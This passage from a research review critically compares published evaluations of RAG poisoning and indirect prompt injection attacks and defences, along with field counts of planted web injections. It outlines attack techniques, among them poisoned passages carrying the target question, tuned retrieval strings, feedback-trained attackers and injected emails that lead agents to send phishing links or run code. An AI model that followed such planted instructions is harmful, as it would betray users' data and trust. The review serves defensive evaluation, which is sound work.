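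Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined 50 clean queries from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three correct passages in the top five. An attacker with five passages can therefore outnumber the correct ones or push them out of the results, while an attacker with one usually has to make the model answer wrongly despite some correct evidence. An ASR of 95% with one passage is a much stronger result than 97% with five.

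The effect of N is hard to judge by comparing papers, though. PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% of the time with one planted passage in the CorruptRAG paper and 62% of the time with five in the benchmark, on the same generator and retriever. Chance could account for the seven-point difference, but Zou and colleagues had found that increasing the number of poisoned texts in the context from one to five raised success from 48% to 100%. Their experiment is better evidence about N because it varied the number of poisoned texts while keeping the system fixed.

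N and k can also change how well a defence appears to work. The CorruptRAG paper and the benchmark, which share five authors, both tested a defence that adds five correct passages written by GPT-4o-mini for each question.

| Attack | N = 1, k = 10: before → after | N = 5, k = 5: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 62% → 11% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 80% | 89% → 14% |
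| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 81% | 88% → 50% |

The two tests report similar success rates for PoisonedRAG but differ by 66 points on CorruptRAG-AS with the defence on. This is probably because the CorruptRAG paper's test retrieves ten passages, enough to include all five correct ones and the planted one, whereas the benchmark retrieves only five of ten competing passages. CorruptRAG-AS kept only 7% of the benchmark's places. The benchmark's correct passages also begin with the target question, which helps them rank highly, and the CorruptRAG paper doesn't mention doing this. The CorruptRAG paper's test mostly measures whether the model accepts the planted passage, while the benchmark also measures whether the passage can stay in the results.

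All these tests assume that only one attacker is trying to change the answer. *PoisonArena* (Chen et al., KDD 2026) studies several attackers competing over the same question. If two attackers want different answers and only one answer can count, their success rates can't add up to more than 100%, so two attacks that each work 97% of the time alone can't both keep that rate when they compete. Three attackers with five planted passages each also can't all fill the same top five results, so an attack that relies on filling the results may lose much of its advantage.

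### Attacks tested by their rivals

Researchers who introduce an attack usually run older attacks as baselines. They have more reason to tune their own attack carefully than to tune the baselines. They also decide how to adapt baselines that were designed for a different purpose.

Prompt injection is a clear example. The attacker plants an instruction to give the target answer instead of a false statement. Whether this beats PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions depends on the paper:

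| Test | N | Generator | Black-box PoisonedRAG | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG paper | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% | 62% |
| CorruptRAG paper | 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 85% |
| Benchmark | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 94% |

Part of the reversal comes from how each group built the baseline, because a baseline's rate describes one group's version of the attack. Zou and colleagues put the target question inside the instruction, and the planted texts made up 73% of the retrieved passages. The benchmark put a separate copy of the question first, as PoisonedRAG does, and the share rose to 91%. Better retrieval of the baseline's texts doesn't explain the whole reversal, because PoisonedRAG also became less successful while its own share stayed at 96%. The benchmark also used a different generator and passage writer.

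A mistake in adapting someone else's method can change a reported rate much more than a tuning advantage does. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) describe such a mistake in their own reimplementation of DRS, a defence that looks for passages that are unusual in directions where clean passages vary little. In an early draft, they estimated those directions from 199 clean documents, too few for 384-dimensional embeddings, and the defence blocked 94.5% of clean medical passages. After they corrected the procedure, it blocked 3.5%.

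Comparisons can also hide differences in what the attackers know. The benchmark's table of attacker knowledge lists PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG as equal because both assume an attacker who knows the target question but has no access to the retriever, the collection or the language model. But CorruptRAG also requires the correct answer, and an attacker who gets it by asking the system must be able to query that system before the attack.

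The gap is wider among the attacks that cause refusals when a trigger appears. In the same table, AgentPoison reached 99% on Natural Questions, BadRAG 35% and Phantom 0%. AgentPoison chooses its trigger by optimisation, and the benchmark lists it as an attack where the attacker knows the document collection. The other two start with a fixed trigger and assume the attacker doesn't know the collection. An attacker who wants to block questions about a particular company can't replace the company's name with whatever string works best as a trigger.

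### The question inside the poisoned passage

Researchers who say they tested PoisonedRAG can mean either of two different texts. The released archive contains only the false statements, and the released code adds the target question to the front of each one before planting it. Researchers who load the archive and skip that step test the false statement alone, which was a much weaker attack in the original experiments on Natural Questions. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt both versions and found that an average of 4.79 of the top five passages were planted ones with the question included, and 2.40 without it. These averages equal 96% and 48%, which match the original figures.

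The copied question also makes poisoned passages easy to detect. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that the poisoned passages contained the target question in eight of them. Five others used text that was easy to detect for another reason, such as repetition or unusual length. In the evaluation of the D-SCAN defence, for example, clean passages were fixed at 100 words and poisoned ones had 119–162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. Two evaluations used neither kind of text, and the published details of the remaining six were insufficient to tell.

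To measure the effect, they deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. They tested RAGuard, a filter for unusual wording and unusual similarity to the query, alongside a trivial check for the question's exact words.

| Filter | Poison missed, question included | Poison missed, question deleted | Clean passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (reimplemented) | 19% | 76% | 6–7% |
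| Check for the question's words | 0% | 88% | 2–3% |

The trivial check beat RAGuard on the standard text, so a good result on that text is little evidence that a filter can recognise false content. Deleting the question had little effect on retrieval in this experiment, since 93% of the shortened passages were still retrieved. However, the collection had only 24,295 documents, and fewer of the shortened passages would be retrieved from the full collection of 2.68 million.

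Filters that look for groups of similar passages rely on another feature of the test, which is that the five planted passages say much the same thing. The released version of TrustRAG removed 99% of the retrieved planted passages when they included the question. But those passages usually filled the top five results, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84 of the 100 queries.

This may explain an odd result in RAG Security Bench, where TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 5% while the system still answered 68% of questions correctly. TrustRAG also prompts the model to use its own knowledge, so many of those answers may not have come from the retrieved passages. TrustRAG might do much worse on private documents, or against an attacker who plants only one passage, because there would be no group for it to detect.

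### Ranking passages and blocking them

Papers on detection sometimes report AUROC, which measures how reliably a filter gives poisoned passages higher suspicion scores than clean ones. A deployed filter also needs a threshold above which it blocks a passage. Suppose clean passages score below 0.05, poisoned ones score about 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If an attacker's edit lowers the poisoned scores to 0.2, AUROC remains perfect because every poisoned passage still scores higher than every clean one, but the filter no longer blocks any of them because 0.2 is below the threshold.

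Something similar happened to a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. On a medical collection, it initially caught every poisoned passage and blocked no clean ones. They then padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with shuffled words. AUROC fell only to 0.953, but at its existing threshold the filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages, and 94% of the planted passages reached the generator.

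The filter had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. Retraining it without the length feature cut the miss rate to 2.6%. Without retraining, resetting the threshold to block 5% of clean passages would have cut the miss rate to 32%, but the operator would first have had to notice the problem.

A different kind of model, trained on the same features, avoided this failure and still caught every padded passage. The study is also small, with four collections and 40 test questions from each. Kumar and Sahaym propose using the poisoned text's length and whether it contains the question to predict which tests are too easy, but the prediction pointed the wrong way for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. Their evidence that giveaways can inflate detection results is much stronger than their evidence that these two properties can identify every affected result.

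Of the 21 surveyed evaluations, 12 left out the share of clean passages that the filter blocks at its chosen threshold. On a financial collection, Kumar and Sahaym's version of TrustRAG's filter missed less than 1% of the poisoned passages but removed 66.5% of the clean ones. Overreliance on AUROC can't be the main problem in this literature, because only one of the 21 evaluations reported any ranking measure.

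## Do published rates overstate or understate the risk in deployed systems?

Published rates can overstate or understate the risk, and sometimes the same experiment does both. Most experiments give the attacker an unusually easy target, which makes the published rate too high for many deployed systems. They also don't let the attacker adapt to the target, which makes the rate too low for a system that a determined attacker has singled out.

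An operator's risk also depends on how often anyone attacks:

expected successes = number of attacks × P(retrieved) × P(success | retrieved).

If an assistant retrieves 1,000 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.5% chance of working, the expected number of successful attacks is five. If it retrieves only two, each with an 80% chance, the expected number is 1.6. Experiments can estimate the success rates, but the number of hostile emails has to be measured in deployed systems.

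### Easy targets

One reason published rates may overstate the risk is that most attacks in RAG Security Bench assume the attacker has the exact question, while real users reword their questions and ask follow-ups. When Shao and colleagues' attacker had to guess the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, the retriever rarely returned the planted passages. PoisonedRAG also succeeded less often when Zhang and colleagues turned questions from the same dataset into conversations.

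Test collections often contain little correct evidence to compete with the planted text, which makes attacks easier. Many tests use a single retriever with no reranker, and others skip retrieval by putting the attacker's text directly into the model's context.

These discounts overlap, so multiplying them all together would be wrong. For example, a passage that never reaches the model can't also be outweighed by correct evidence. Some of the test conditions that favor the attacker are also realistic. Correct evidence may be just as scarce on a company wiki, and an attacker doesn't need inside knowledge to guess that customers will ask about refunds.

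### Getting an instruction retrieved

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tests the assumption that an injected instruction will reach the model. In some earlier evaluations, the user asked about the latest email, which was the malicious one. Others used a collection containing a single malicious text, or required the user's question to include words the attacker had chosen. The rates from such tests measure how often an attack succeeds once the malicious text has been retrieved, even when the papers don't describe them that way.

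The researchers used 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions from each. For each question, they planted one text telling the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether it reached the top five results. On its own, this text was never retrieved from any collection.

PoisonedRAG's false statements were often retrieved without any added text because a false answer is about the same subject as the question. A general-purpose command isn't, so the difficulty of getting text retrieved mainly affects injected commands.

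Copying the query into the text is the usual simple way to get it retrieved, but it helped unevenly. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it got the text retrieved only about 20% of the time. However, the comparison seems to have limited the copy to 20 tokens, and ArguAna's queries average 193 words, so the low rate may come from copying only a small part of each query.

Adding a string of ten tokens tuned to the embedding model raised the average retrieval rate to 94.1%. The rate was 74% on MS MARCO, 77.5% on ArguAna, 87.6% on a collection of COVID-19 research and at least 97.8% on the other eight collections. It depended on how closely the best clean passages matched the question, which agrees with the benchmark's results on expanded collections. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

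This attacker still gets a lot of help, including the exact question and up to 150,000 queries to the target's own embedding model. Paraphrasing the question lowered success by less than ten points on most collections. Building the strings for a different embedding model lowered it more. In a test of eight models on a financial collection, the strings reached the top five results for 90–100% of questions on the model they were built for, but for an average of 61% on the others. On OpenAI's model, strings built for other models did so for only 0–30% of questions.

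The paper points out that strings transferred well within the Qwen family, but this was mostly because the Qwen models were easy to attack. Strings from other Qwen models transferred to them 91% of the time on average, and strings from outside the family 81% of the time. All the transfer rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten questions per pair of models, so small differences mean little.

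After retrieval, the attack still had to control the model's answer. It forced the answer "Yes" about 65% of the time on average across small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families. The researchers then tested email agents on one user's messages from the Enron archive, using ten questions and one malicious email for each question. In the table, "in context" means the researchers assumed the malicious email had been retrieved, and "end to end" means the agent had to find the email, which contained both a tuned string and a copy of the question.

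| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, in context | GPT-4o, end to end | GPT-4o-mini, in context | GPT-4o-mini, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 98% | 44% | 84% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 77% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Run malicious code, single agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Run malicious code, several agents | 58% | 80% | 54% | 36% |

Tests that assume the attacker's email is retrieved can report a success rate that is too low as well as one that is too high. A real search can only reduce the chance that the model sees the email, but the text added to help the retriever find it also changes what the model reads, and may make the instruction look more relevant to the task. Chance probably explains some of the differences between rates too, because each rate comes from five runs of the same ten questions.

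The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 2% with a single agent to 80% with several, an increase too large to be chance. The paper suggests that the agent running the code trusts it because it comes from another agent, and never sees the user's request. The researchers also changed the injected text for the multi-agent system, so the architecture may not explain the whole increase.

Retrieval also looks like less of a barrier in the email tests than in the 11 collections. In four of the five tasks, copying the question was enough to get the email retrieved every time. However, the researchers didn't test rerankers, hybrid search or any deployed product, and both GPT-4o models are old.

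### What feedback adds

An attacker who can see whether an attack worked can improve the next attempt. In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write poisoned passages, using only the target system's answers to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The attacker knew nothing about the system's components.

One target combined two embedding models with a reranker. With one planted passage per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded 36% of the time on average across four language models and three datasets, while the trained attacker succeeded 74% of the time. The gap was largest on Natural Questions with GLM4-9B, where the rates were 29% and 94%.

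Training alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test with a simpler retriever, three planted passages and Qwen3-8B, Lv and colleagues also trained an attacker without the success signal, but still rewarded it for including the target answer and matching the question's words.

| Attacker | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52% | 75% | 48% |
| Trained without feedback | 48% | 76% | 20% |
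| Trained with feedback | 72% | 82% | 78% |

Without feedback, the trained attacker was no better than PoisonedRAG on two datasets and much worse on the third. Feedback raised its scores on the three datasets by 24, 6 and 58 points.

The individual rates may depend a lot on how each training run went. With one planted passage on Natural Questions and GLM4-9B as the generator, the trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time against the complex retriever and 72% against the simple one. With InternLM2.5-7B as the generator, it did worse against the complex retriever (62%) than the simple one (89%). It's hard to see why a more complex retriever would help the attacker with one generator and hurt it with another.

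Training the attack also took hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting text and questioning the system, which a company might notice on its internal wiki. A public chatbot that indexes user reviews would give an attacker more opportunity. Rewriting the user's question before searching, a simple defence that the attack had not been trained against, reduced the success rate only from 94% to 76%.

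### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

The gap between fixed and trained attacks is even larger for injected commands, and the evidence comes from much newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it on six other models without further training. They compared it with the standard fixed attack from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection tests covering shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

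| Target model | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, one try | Trained attacker, within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

Testing with only the fixed attack would make the first five models look equally safe. DeepSeek-v4-flash would look as safe as Gemini-3.6-flash, although the trained attacker beat DeepSeek about 11 times as often as Gemini on a single try. SecOPD, a defence that trains a model to resist attackers who adapt, would look close to a solution because its attack success rate was 3.6%.

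More tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem. With no successes in 560 independent trials, the 95% interval for the true success rate already ends at about 0.7%. That estimate is precise, but it covers only one old attack, which developers have had plenty of time to train their models against.

Even an adaptive attack can score 0% because the attacker is weak. Two earlier methods for training attackers never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra on this benchmark, even with ten tries per test. Yin and colleagues reached success rates of 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra within ten tries. They started from a small open model with four billion parameters and used the same learning algorithm as one of the failed methods, but organised the training differently. The targets were the same, so the earlier methods scored 0% because their attackers had failed to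 learn.

A 0% success rate for an old attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. It shows that the defence stops the attacks that take the least effort, which is useful if the system mostly faces those. To show more, researchers need to let the attacker train against the defended system, report how much training it got, and check that the same attacker can beat a comparable system.

The trained attacker's rates also need some discounting. Yin and colleagues trained it on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks and included those tasks in the overall results. On GPT-6-Luna, the attacker succeeded within ten tries on 80% of the GitHub tests but only about 32% of the others. The benchmark also puts the malicious text in material the agent reads during its task, so these rates don't account for the chance that a retriever would miss it. None of the six targets is a Claude model, the family that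 resisted best in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

The skill did carry over to AgentDojo, a different benchmark with 629 tests. The attacker trained up to GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded against that model in 72.5% of tests within ten tries, and the one trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded against Terra in 29.9%. The fixed attack again scored 0% against both models.

Extra training on a new target, Muse-Spark-1.2, raised the attacker's success rate within ten tries from 35.5% to 82.3%. The resulting attacker reached 73.9% on Muse-Spark-1.3, although Meta had reported that the newer version was better at resisting injections. Upgrading a model may therefore not protect an operator from an attacker trained on the previous version.

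### Attacks in the field

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports the largest count of planted instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases, reviewed the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. This is a lower bound, because the search could miss disguised instructions, those in other languages, and anything behind a login.

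Most of these weren't attacks of the kind that researchers usually test. Site owners had written about 80% of them. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, of which 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage. Thousands of others tried to protect content from reuse or to expose bots, and 1,521 tried to improve the reputation of a product, person or website. Only 13 tried to steal data. (One injection could have several purposes.)

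The injections also had low success rates. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, each supplied in four formats. Small models followed the instructions 8% of the time when they received plain text, and closed commercial models followed them 0.6% of the time across all formats. These rates are probably closer than a laboratory rate of 80% to what an ordinary browsing assistant encounters. But they describe fixed text that nobody had tuned to the models, so, like AgentDyn's zeros, they don't show that the models would resist a trained attacker.

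Other field reports have similar findings. In April 2026, Google reported that a search of several web crawls had found mainly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries and recommendations, and messages meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The crawls left out most social media.

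Some of the attempts are clearly criminal. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker.

There is better evidence that real products have been vulnerable. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* cites EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a poisoned email could extract private data without the user clicking anything. The security company Aim found and reported the flaw, so EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible but is not evidence that criminals used it.

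None of these sources measures how often planted text changes what deployed systems tell their users or do for them. The two web searches looked for commands, so they couldn't find false statements that contain no suspicious phrase, such as a forged refund policy or a false claim about who runs a company. To measure these, operators would have to save the passages behind each answer and check a sample of them against reliable sources.
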